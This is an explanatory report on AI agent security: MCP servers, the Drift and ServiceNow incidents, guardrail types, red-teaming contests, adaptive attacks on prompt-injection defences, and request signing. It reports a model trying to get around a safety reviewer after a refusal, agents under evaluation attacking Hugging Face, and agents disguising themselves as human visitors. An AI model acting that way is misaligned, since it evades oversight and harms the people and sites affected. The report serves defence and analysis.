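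Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, and the support agent was one too when it followed the email asking for fifty customers' addresses. Naming Dana alongside the agent and having the server check both their rights wouldn't have stopped that request, because Dana may look up any customer. Delegation limits the damage only when the person named has narrower rights than the agent, as a verified customer would.

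An MCP server can become a confused deputy without prompt injection. Suppose an administrator logs the supplier's server in to the mail-order company's web shop once, and the server stores the token for later order lookups. Then a second program calls the server, perhaps an agent belonging to another customer of the supplier. If the server doesn't distinguish between the two callers, it uses the stored token for both, and the second caller receives the mail-order company's orders. The shop can't detect this because both requests come from the same server with a valid token.

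### A study of servers that cannot tell callers apart

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*. They attribute it to server developers rather than to a flaw in the MCP specification, which lets a server reuse an authorization but doesn't prescribe which callers that authorization should cover. To measure how common the problem is, they used a program called MCPAuthChecker to analyse the code of 6,137 open-source MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript.

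The program finds the point in the code where a tool call starts to take effect. It then traces the possible routes from there to sensitive operations, such as running a command, reading a file or contacting another service, and searches for a check that applies to the current call. Because a check in the code may still rely on someone else's earlier login, the researchers tested unclear cases by running the server on their own machine, calling the tool and watching whether the call went through.

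They flagged 2,846 servers, or 46.4%. In the detailed results, 1,279 servers had tools with no authorization check. Another 242 had tools that checked only once, typically at startup, and reused the result, as in the web-shop example. The largest group, 1,639, checked while running but relied on information left in memory or applied the checks inconsistently. Some servers fall into more than one group.

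The percentage is uncertain. The detailed results cover only about 5,400 servers, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the other 700 or so. If the program never classified them, the flagged share is closer to 53%. The true share could also be lower than reported because of detection errors. In a test on sampled projects, the step that detects authorization missed 7.7% of cases in Python and 9.9% in JavaScript and TypeScript. If the missed cases were real authorization checks, as the paper's wording suggests, each miss could have made a protected tool look unprotected.

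A larger limitation is that Huang and colleagues studied code and did not test deployed systems. Their attack assumes that a legitimate user has already authorized the server and that the attacker can reach it over the network. A local server that uses only the standard streams may not check its callers and may have little need to. The 46.4% is therefore the share of published projects with a risky pattern, and it can't be added to or compared with the share of live servers that lack authentication.

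Huang and colleagues also examined 87 popular MCP-related projects, each with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub. Eight (about 9%) had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. That share is far below the automated figure, but it counts only problems with this severe consequence. The developers of two projects said others had already reported similar problems, and a third project's latest release had fixed the flaw. Popularity offered no obvious protection in the automated analysis, where only 23 of the roughly 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 stars passed.

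The paper recommends giving each connection its own session, tied to the caller's identity, and checking every tool call against that session. Its sample code compares a stored identifier with a name that the caller supplies. Unless the server also verifies that the name belongs to the caller, anyone who knows the right name can pass the check.

### Salesloft Drift: valid tokens in the wrong hands

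Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use to talk to customers. Salesloft, which makes sales software, bought it in 2024. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and approved the connection through OAuth. Drift's operators kept the resulting tokens in their own cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS).

Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's account of the breach, which is based on an investigation by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant. Between March and June 2025, an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded material from its code repositories and added a guest user. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. According to the Google Threat Intelligence Group, the intruder used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large volumes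 of data from Salesforce customers. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens without checking who presented them. The tokens were genuine, and nothing tied them to Drift's own machines. The Hacker News reports that the thief also took refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens without another login. The intrusion could therefore have continued after an access token expired.

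The Salesloft–Drift data theft was so large because one supplier held standing access to hundreds of companies' data. The attackers did not need to trick a language model. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that most customers probably saw Drift as just an approved app, even though their Salesforce data depended on the security of Salesloft's cloud.

Drift was easier to shut out because it had a separate connection to Salesforce. The security company Field Effect reports that Salesloft revoked all connections between Drift and Salesforce on 20 August, and that Salesforce then disabled its other integrations with Salesloft. But according to a news report by Çelebi (2025), the stolen data included passwords, AWS keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake, and revoking Drift's access did not cancel those. On 28 August Google confirmed that the theft extended to tokens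 for Drift Email, which gave limited access to some Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to replace the credentials of every application they had connected to Drift.

Salesloft isolated Drift's systems, took them offline and replaced the stolen credentials, according to The Record. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that Mandiant verified the separation between Drift's systems and Salesloft's. These steps contained the break-in, but none ties a token to the program it was meant for. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder entered its GitHub account or reached the tokens, or why the company had stored them in that cloud environment.

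### ServiceNow: an email address as proof of identity

Organisations use ServiceNow's platform to handle IT requests and other internal work. Employees can send it requests through external chat programs such as Slack. When a message arrives, the platform should check that it comes from an approved program and then identify the employee who wrote it.

Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that the checks on both the program and the employee failed in the channels ServiceNow had added for AI agents. A program proved it was approved by presenting a fixed secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. The platform identified the employee by email address alone, without a second proof such as a code from a phone. An outsider with the secret and an employee's email address could therefore bypass the company's normal login and act as that employee.

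According to AppOmni, this impersonation alone would have done little harm, because the platform sent its replies to a preset address that the attacker didn't control. But ServiceNow also shipped an example agent that could create records in any table. A user with the right permissions could run it even if the customer had never made it available in a chat channel. In AppOmni's demonstration, an outsider posing as an administrator got the agent to create a new administrator account. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) says that the researchers created a malicious agent, but AppOmni's own disclosure describes using an existing agent.

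The example agent asked for confirmation before it created the account and again before it granted administrator rights. The outsider confirmed both times, and the platform treated the replies as the administrator's. Human approval gives no protection if the system can't tell who is approving. A delegation record would have had the same weakness, since it would have identified the agent correctly but wrongly listed the administrator as the person it was acting for. Separate limits on the agent could still have helped, because an agent without the right to create accounts couldn't have created one for anyone.

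AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* quotes ServiceNow's statement that on 30 October it updated most of the systems it hosts. The public entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), was published on 12 January 2026 and rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to Red Hot Cyber, ServiceNow said at the time that it knew of no attack on a customer using the flaw, so this was a demonstrated weakness rather than a known theft like the Drift case.

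AppOmni sells a security product for ServiceNow agents, so its claim that the flaw is the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found calls for some caution. But ServiceNow itself confirms in the public entry that someone without a login could impersonate a user and do anything that user was allowed to do.

ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the example agent. AppOmni warns that customers may have built similar agents or set up other channels that accept an email address alone as proof of identity. It recommends requiring a second proof whenever the platform links an outside message to an employee's account, and switching off unused agents.

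## Guardrails and containment: what deployed agents have and how well they work

In the ServiceNow demonstration, the agent asked for approval twice and the attacker gave it both times. The mail-order company can lose data even without an impostor, because the agent's request for fifty customers' addresses passes every access check. The company's guardrails and containment then determine whether the addresses leave the company.

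### Four kinds of guardrail

Vendors use the word "guardrail" for several different safeguards, which fail in different ways.

A trained refusal is part of the model. The developer trains the model on examples of attacks until it usually ignores or declines the instructions they contain. The same model that processes an email also has to recognise any attack in it, with no separate check.

A text filter is a separate program that checks the model's input or output. Some filters are classifiers, models that sort text into harmful and harmless, and an attacker can look for wording that gets past both the classifier and the main model. Other filters apply a fixed rule. For example, the company could block any reply that contains more than one customer's address. No argument in the email would change that rule, but the rule could miss addresses written in a form its author didn't expect.

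Limits on tools and permissions restrict what the agent can do. The company could leave out the refund tool, or have `find_customer` return only one record per email. Ordinary code in the host or server enforces these limits, whatever request the model writes.

Human approval holds an action until a person agrees to it. For example, an employee might have to approve every reply that contains customer data, though they may well approve the hundredth reply of the day without reading it. Approval is more reliable when the software running the agent holds every such reply, because the model can't skip the pause. If the company only instructs the model to ask before risky actions, an email that misleads the model can also stop it from asking.

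Containment restricts the agent from outside. The agent could run in a sandbox, which is a closed-off computing environment, or a network rule could let its machine connect only to the mail server and the database. Unlike a short tool list, these limits still hold if the agent gets around its tools. They matter most for agents that can run commands, because a command can do almost anything the machine permits. They would do little against the email about fifty customers, because the addresses would leave by email, which the support agent has to be able to send.

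| Safeguard | Example for the support agent | Does it depend on a model's judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model ignores the request for fifty addresses | Yes |
| Text filter | A classifier flags the email, or a rule blocks replies with several addresses | Yes for a classifier, no for a fixed rule |
| Tool and permission limits | `find_customer` returns one record per email | No |
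| Human approval | Dana approves replies with customer data | Only if the model chooses when to ask |
| Containment | The machine can reach only the mail server and the database | No |

Kim and colleagues similarly distinguish model-based from system-level defences and treat the two as layers of one defence. A safeguard that is independent of the model can still be poor, because an administrator can set permissions far too broadly.

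OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's report on its tests of the model, gives some idea of how well user approval works when the model has to ask for it. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and get the user's consent. It tested several models in workplace applications with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. With the policy, the share of cases in which the older GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. The policy helped GPT-6 Astra much less, lowering its rate from 3.4% to 3.0%.

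OpenAI's coding agent Codex also has a reviewer model, which checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks those it rates unsafe. Such a guardrail has to withstand the agent itself as well as outside attackers. In tests that began just after a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the reviewer in 5% of runs. It mostly retried a similar command, but in 0.3% of cases it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra made no such attempt.

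Containment has also failed in AI labs' own tests and training. OpenAI tightened its controls after agents under evaluation attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It also paused a large training run and restarted it only after new security requirements were in place.

### What developers document

The 2025 AI Agent Index is the fullest public count of these safeguards. From 95 candidates, Staufer and colleagues selected 30 publicly available products that perform general tasks with little supervision and have many users or a prominent developer. Twelve are chat applications, five are browser or computer-use agents, and 13 are platforms for automating business work.

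The researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 products, 1,350 in all, using public documents as of 31 December 2025. They did not test the products. Seven specialists each took a category of fields across all the products, and a second person reviewed every entry.

| What the public documents show | Products |
|---|---|
| No guardrails documented | 9 of 30 |
| Limits on tools' permissions and actions | 8 of 30 |
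| Defences against prompt injection | 7 of 30 |
| Sandboxing or an isolated virtual machine | 9 of 30 |
| Guardrail options for the customer, but no containment | 7 of 13 enterprise products |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 of 30 |
| No internal safety results | 25 of 30 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 of 30 |

One product can appear in several rows, so the rows can't be added up. Sandboxing is most common in developer tools and browser agents, which makes sense because they run code or visit websites that anyone could have written. ChatGPT Agent, for example, works on a virtual computer whose command line has limited network access.

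Human approval is less consistent. Three command-line tools require approval before sensitive steps such as editing files or running commands, and four browser agents require it only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Perplexity's browser agent Comet works on its own once given a task, and the user can't easily intervene until it finishes. Some enterprise platforms let a customer stop all its agents at once but not an individual agent. If the mail-order company's support agent started sending out addresses on such a platform, the company would have to stop its other agents too.

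Eight of the 45 fields in the AI Agent Index concern safety and testing. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields across the 30 products. Enterprise products had the most gaps (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%). These eight fields make up 18% of the index but about 59% of its 227 empty entries. According to the index's website, developers disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

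The 135 entries marked "None found" mean that the researchers found no documentation of a protection, which doesn't prove that it is missing. A developer may describe its safeguards only to paying customers, and the researchers, who read documents in English and Mandarin, may have missed some in other languages. The nine products without documented guardrails might all have some, but a customer comparing products would have no way of knowing.

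Good documentation doesn't show that a product is safe either. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields, while Manus had information in one. Both are among the eight products with known security incidents or reported concerns. Popular products attract more researchers looking for flaws, so a product with no reported problems may only have had less scrutiny. The index is about a year old, and many of its products now run on newer models.

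### Why agent builders leave safeguards to the customer

The mail-order company probably built its support agent on an enterprise platform, the type of product with the most gaps. Staufer and colleagues found that builder platforms such as Zapier and Salesforce generally offer optional guardrail modules and publish little about built-in protection. They describe the finished agent as a joint product of the platform and the customer, neither of which fully controls or can see the other's contribution.

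The company deploying an agent has to set some of its limits, because the platform's developer can't know that the company's support team never needs fifty customer records at once, or that a change of address is routine while a refund isn't. But the company can't inspect the model. Nine of the 30 products let companies choose among models from several providers, so a company may also decide how well its agent resists attacks without having the information to do so.

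The reason is weaker for containment and for default settings. A platform that runs its customers' agents can isolate them from one another without knowing what each customer sells. It can also start with strict settings and let customers loosen them, as HubSpot partly does with its Breeze agents. These require approval for actions by default, but a customer can change that, and agents that start automatically can run without approval.

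Breeze works mostly on the customer's internal databases, and Staufer and colleagues argue that this creates a natural sandbox that limits its effect on the outside world. But the sandbox does little to protect the databases themselves, which may hold a company's most sensitive information. HubSpot also commissioned a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, but published neither its methods nor its results.

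### What happened when thousands of people attacked agents

Evidence on whether guardrails work comes mainly from red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a red-teaming contest that its organisers called the largest public one to date. Gray Swan AI, a company that tests how well models resist attacks, ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers.

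In a competition with prizes worth $171,800, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break explicit rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. The competition covered 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. The agents had simulated tools, and the organisers hid which model was which. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants repeatedly got every model to engage in every type of forbidden behaviour.

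About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the published average success rate is 12.7% because the organisers divided successes by user sessions, and one session could apparently contain many attempts. By their measure, direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. The indirect rate matters more for the support agent because its attackers reach it by email.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. A single attack produced a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the share approached 100% for most models. These rates are high partly because every attack in the set had already worked on some model. They are a fair guide to what someone could do with a collection of proven attacks, but they overstate what a beginner could do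 unaided.

A later Gray Swan contest, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested only indirect injection. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a web page. An attack normally counted as a success only if the agent carried out a specific harmful action and its final message to the user showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

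Unlike most real attackers, participants saw the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore present their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so some of them work for companies whose models were tested. The organisers did hide model names from participants, which makes it harder to favour a product.

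Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded in the later contest, close to the 3.4% of the year before. The similar rates don't show that nothing had improved, because the models, scenarios and participants had all changed, and attackers now also had to hide the attack from the user.

### Defences that work until someone studies them

Many of the defences a company can add to a model look excellent in the studies that introduce them. Researchers often test a new defence on a fixed list of known attacks, which is called a static test. A real attacker can find out how the defence works and change the attack until it succeeds. An adaptive test tries to imitate this process.

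In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user, rather than an outsider, tries to get around a model's rules. The researchers used several search methods, including a program that generated many variants of an attack, scored how close each came to success, and used the scores to produce better ones. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

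Two of the defences would be easy for the mail-order company to adopt. One marks the trusted parts of the text and tells the model to rely on those, and the other repeats the user's task after the untrusted material. A benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but the adaptive search raised the rate above 95% for both defences. With either defence, the same model still has to judge whether to follow an instruction in the email.

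In these tests, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. A criminal trying to steal fifty addresses might give up much sooner. But another team reported similar results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time.

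Adaptive attackers also did much worse against a check that didn't rely on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against more than 20,000 attacks, using an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets planted in the model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary application code to check each response before the user saw it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks.

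A planted secret is unusually easy for a filter to protect because it should never appear in a response. A customer's address is harder, because the support agent must send it to that customer and nobody else. The filter also checked only responses to the user, so it would not have detected a harmful tool call, such as an unwanted change to a database record. The study is good evidence for moving checks out of the model when someone can specify exactly what to forbid, but exact rules aren't always possible.

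### Success rates in the system cards of 2026

The newest models resist prompt injection much better than those in the 2025 contest. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's July 2026 system card. On a Gray Swan benchmark, a single attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Against the best model from another company, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 16.5% of the time.

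In September, OpenAI reported an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards switched on, and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's contests of early 2026. Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. The two tests must have differed, because Sol scored 27.0% in OpenAI's card and 20.0% in Anthropic's. Each card is useful mainly for comparing the models in it.

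The results of OpenAI's internal tests look even better. The success rate of indirect attacks, averaged over single attempts, fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model trained to find weaknesses in other models (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist attacks, so Astra may do worse against an unfamiliar attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes of the Sol figure that such a percentage is not the probability of a breach in production.

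The same model can also get very different scores depending on where the agent works and who attacks it.

- In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded.
- Opus 4.8 had a rate of 0.5% per attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, and on 2.09% with additional safeguards.
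- The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

The last result is impressive because a browsing agent reads text from strangers on almost every page. Still, zero out of 129 is statistically compatible with about 2% of similar scenarios being vulnerable, and attackers will look for those. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

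Some models that a company might choose still resist attacks poorly. In December 2026 Gray Swan published a comparison of models that it says it funded itself. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If the mail-order company switched to such a model to save money or keep its data in-house, it could lose most of its protection against injected emails, even if it changed nothing else.

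### How a small rate grows over many attempts

A rate of 0.2% seems negligible, but an attacker who fails can send another email. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds and *n* the number of attempts. If every attempt has the same probability and none affects another, the probability of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each email succeeds with probability *p* = 0.002, the agent withstands 100 emails with probability 0.998^100, or about 0.819, so the attacker has an 18.1% chance of at least one success. That chance passes 50% after 347 emails and reaches 86.5% after 1,000. With *p* = 0.005, the attacker needs only 139 emails for better than even odds, and sending a few hundred costs almost nothing.

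The calculation depends on the attempts being independent and equally likely to succeed, which can be checked against published results for several attempts. The results for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
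| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula is too pessimistic every time, and the error is large when there are many attempts, probably because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose half of all scenarios are immune and attacks on the other half succeed 9.4% of the time. The average success rate for one attempt is 4.7%, as for Opus 4.5. After 100 attempts, attacks have succeeded in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios, so the overall rate is about 50% rather than the 99% the formula gives. The mail-order company's own agent may therefore be much safer or much less safe than the average, and the company can't find out which from a system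 card.

If an attacker learns from failures, the error goes the other way, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Dziemian and colleagues found that the share of successful attempts stayed roughly constant throughout their contest. The average across hundreds of people and 41 scenarios therefore seems stable, but one determined person's attempts on one agent may still not be independent.

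The company could also notice hundreds of strange emails and block them. An attacker can avoid this by sending one email to each of 1,000 companies. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, two emails would work on average, even if the attempts aren't independent. The successes would probably come in clusters, because almost all the products in the AI Agent Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and an email that works on one company's agent has a good chance of working on others with the same model.

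A limit outside the model reduces the loss from each successful attack, though it doesn't change these odds. If `find_customer` returns one record per email instead of fifty, two successful attacks give the attacker two records rather than 100.

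## Identification: how an agent shows outsiders what it is

The mail-order company also has to deal with agents that other people run. Suppose its web shop receives a request for the page of a winter coat. The request could come from a person who clicked a link, a crawler copying the catalogue for a search engine, or a shopping agent about to buy the coat for a customer. The shop might want to show the person other coats, slow the crawler down and check that the agent's user wants the purchase, but the three requests can look identical when they arrive.

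### What a shop can learn from a request

Every web request comes from a network address and includes headers, which are short labelled lines that the sender's software fills in. One of them, the user-agent header, names that software. An agent can identify itself there, but other software can give the same name, because the sender can enter any name.

A network address is harder to fake, because the shop's reply goes to that address. An operator that runs its agents on its own machines can publish their addresses, and the shop can check each request against the list. This doesn't work for an agent in a browser on the customer's laptop, because the agent's requests come from her home connection.

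Neither method shows the shop who the user is or what she wants. If the agent logs in to her account, the shop learns that the agent has access to it, but not whether she asked for this coat at this price.

| What the shop wants to know | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an agent? | A name in the user-agent header | Anyone can write any name |
| Which operator runs it? | Published network addresses, or a digital signature | Addresses don't cover agents on users' own machines, and signatures need a well-guarded key |
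| Did the user approve this purchase? | A record of the purchase that the user has signed | The shop and the payment firm must support the scheme |

### What developers document

The AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, reports that only seven of 30 products had published stable user-agent names and address ranges at the end of 2025. Six used names like that of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so they resembled ordinary visitors. At least 17 fit neither description. ChatGPT Agent was the only product that signed its requests.

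Staufer and colleagues describe the six agents as mimicking human traffic. Some of the resemblance may be a side effect of the design, though the shop can't distinguish that from a deliberate disguise. An agent working inside a customer's real browser sends that browser's name and connects from the customer's IP address.

For 21 of the 30 products, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or outsiders by default that they are dealing with AI. Enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys the agent, so the mail-order company would have to decide whether its support agent's emails say that AI wrote them.

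### Why robots.txt fits agents badly

Website owners have long used a text file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary. The developers of six of the 30 products say their crawlers respect it. Sixteen products have no clear public statement about robots.txt, access methods or the handling of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out. Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

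Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, argues that a user's assistant needn't follow robots.txt because it works "just like a human assistant" who fetches a page on request. The argument has some merit, because robots.txt exists mainly to restrain programs that copy whole sites, and an agent that opens one page for one customer doesn't do that. The argument is weaker when an agent opens hundreds of pages to compare prices across forty shops.

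The file also can't express the rule the mail-order company would probably want, which is to allow agents to order for logged-in customers and turn away all others. It can keep a named program away from certain pages, but only if the program gives its real name. Staufer and colleagues cite a report by Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, that undeclared Perplexity crawlers used generic names to avoid blocks. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

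### How a signed request works

A digital signature lets a site check which operator sent a request without relying on a name or an address. The method comes from the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421), an internet standard published in 2024. The operator creates two linked keys and signs its requests with the private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature but not to make one.

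Suppose the mail-order company's support agent asks the courier's website where a parcel is.

1. The agent's software chooses which parts of the request to sign, such as the courier's domain and the page it wants. It adds the time, an expiry time and a label for the key.
2. It writes these parts in a fixed format, one to a line. The result is the signature base, which looks roughly like this:

```
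"@method": GET
"@authority": courier.example
"@path": /track/48213
"signature-agent": "mailorder.example"
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent");created=1796083200;expires=1796083260;keyid="k1"
```

3. It computes a signature from this text and the private key, and attaches two headers to the request. `Signature-Input` lists the signed parts, the times and the key label, while `Signature` contains the signature itself.
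4. The courier's server reads the list and decides whether it is good enough. It might refuse a signature that has expired or doesn't cover the domain.
5. The server gets the public key that matches the label.
6. It rebuilds the signature base from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If someone changed the page address on the way, the rebuilt text differs and the check fails.
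7. The server then answers the request or refuses it.

The second step needs a fixed format because machines between the agent and the courier may legitimately rearrange parts of a request. The standard's strict rules let the agent and the courier produce the same text despite many such changes.

RFC 9421 does not specify how the courier finds the right public key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a method for crawlers and agents. The request contains a `Signature-Agent` header that points to the operator, and the operator publishes its public keys in a standard list at a fixed address on its site. The courier can then check the signature of an operator it has never dealt with.

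A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. sysdesign-wiki's *HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421)* gives an example signature that covers the site's domain and the `Signature-Agent` header but not the page. Someone who captured the request could reuse its signature for another page on the same site until the signature expired. If the signature left out the domain as well, a dishonest site that received it could use it to pose as the agent on other sites. To protect an order, the signature must also cover a digest (a short fingerprint) of the request body, which usually contains the item and quantity.

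Signing is easiest for agents like ChatGPT Agent, which works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so the private key can stay with OpenAI. An agent on a customer's laptop can't keep a shared key secret, and neither can a desktop program that uses OAuth to log in. The operator could give each installation its own key, but that makes individual users easier to track. It could instead sign each request on its servers, but that sends more of the users' browsing through the operator.

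### What a valid signature doesn't prove

The courier now knows that whoever controls `mailorder.example` signed the request. That is useful if the courier already has a contract with the company. If the domain is unfamiliar, the signature proves very little, because a thief can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly.

A signature can't show that the agent will behave well, but unlike a shared network address, it gives the courier a reliable name to block or complain to afterwards.

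A related draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a description of their agent, including its purpose and expected request rate. The courier could compare the declared rate with the agent's actual rate, but it would find the purpose much harder to check because the operator can write anything there.

The operator's signature also doesn't show that the user consented. If a shopping agent orders five coats when its user asked for one, the order still has a valid signature, which proves only which company's agent placed it.

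### Request signing and payment credentials in late 2026

The general signing standard is finished, but the part that adapts it to agents isn't. Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts in May 2025, with a working demonstration. The September 2026 version, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, is a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force and is still marked "Work in Progress". A site that builds on the draft now may have to update its software when the details change.

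Payment companies and AI developers have tried to supply the missing evidence of consent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. If the customer is present at checkout, she signs the final basket, including its items and price. If the agent will buy without her, she signs conditions in advance, such as one winter coat for at most $150. The shop and the payment firm can then compare the order with what she signed, and an order for five coats would fail that check.

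Two other schemes appeared in autumn 2025. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, the agent gives the shop a payment token that works only for that seller and up to a set amount, which limits the loss if someone steals it. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on HTTP Message Signatures and helps shops recognise agents that Visa has approved.

A mandate that the customer signs for the final basket is much better evidence than one she signs in advance. Suppose a dishonest seller hides text in a product page that steers the agent to a worthless coat for $149, and the purchase meets every condition she signed in advance. If she had to approve the actual coat, she might notice the mistake, but she would lose some of the convenience that made her use an agent.

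### Amazon and Perplexity's Comet

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, whose assistant can log in to customers' Amazon accounts and place orders. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers, according to *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), an account by the law firm Jones Day.

According to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026), Perplexity argued in its appeal that its agent acts no differently from a customer who visits the shop with a browser. It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising income, because agents "don't have eyeballs" for the advertisements, a remark quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

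Amazon sees an agent's maker as a separate business that stands between shop and customer. It made this argument most fully in September 2026, when it blocked Meta's new assistant Muse and said that Muse, too, had failed to identify itself. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, quotes a spokesperson who said such applications should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision whether to take part. The spokesperson compared them to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants. Amazon also objected that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details, although Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

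Both comparisons are partly right. Comet acts on one customer's instructions in her own account, as a browser does, but a company's servers choose the steps, as with a delivery app. One fault at that company could therefore produce wrong orders from thousands of customers at once. A shop has a fair interest in knowing about that risk, whoever the law regards as the visitor.

The courts have mainly considered the narrower question of whether Perplexity broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US federal law against hacking. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that it probably had. She wrote that Comet enters accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. Her order against Perplexity never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states,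 put it on hold.

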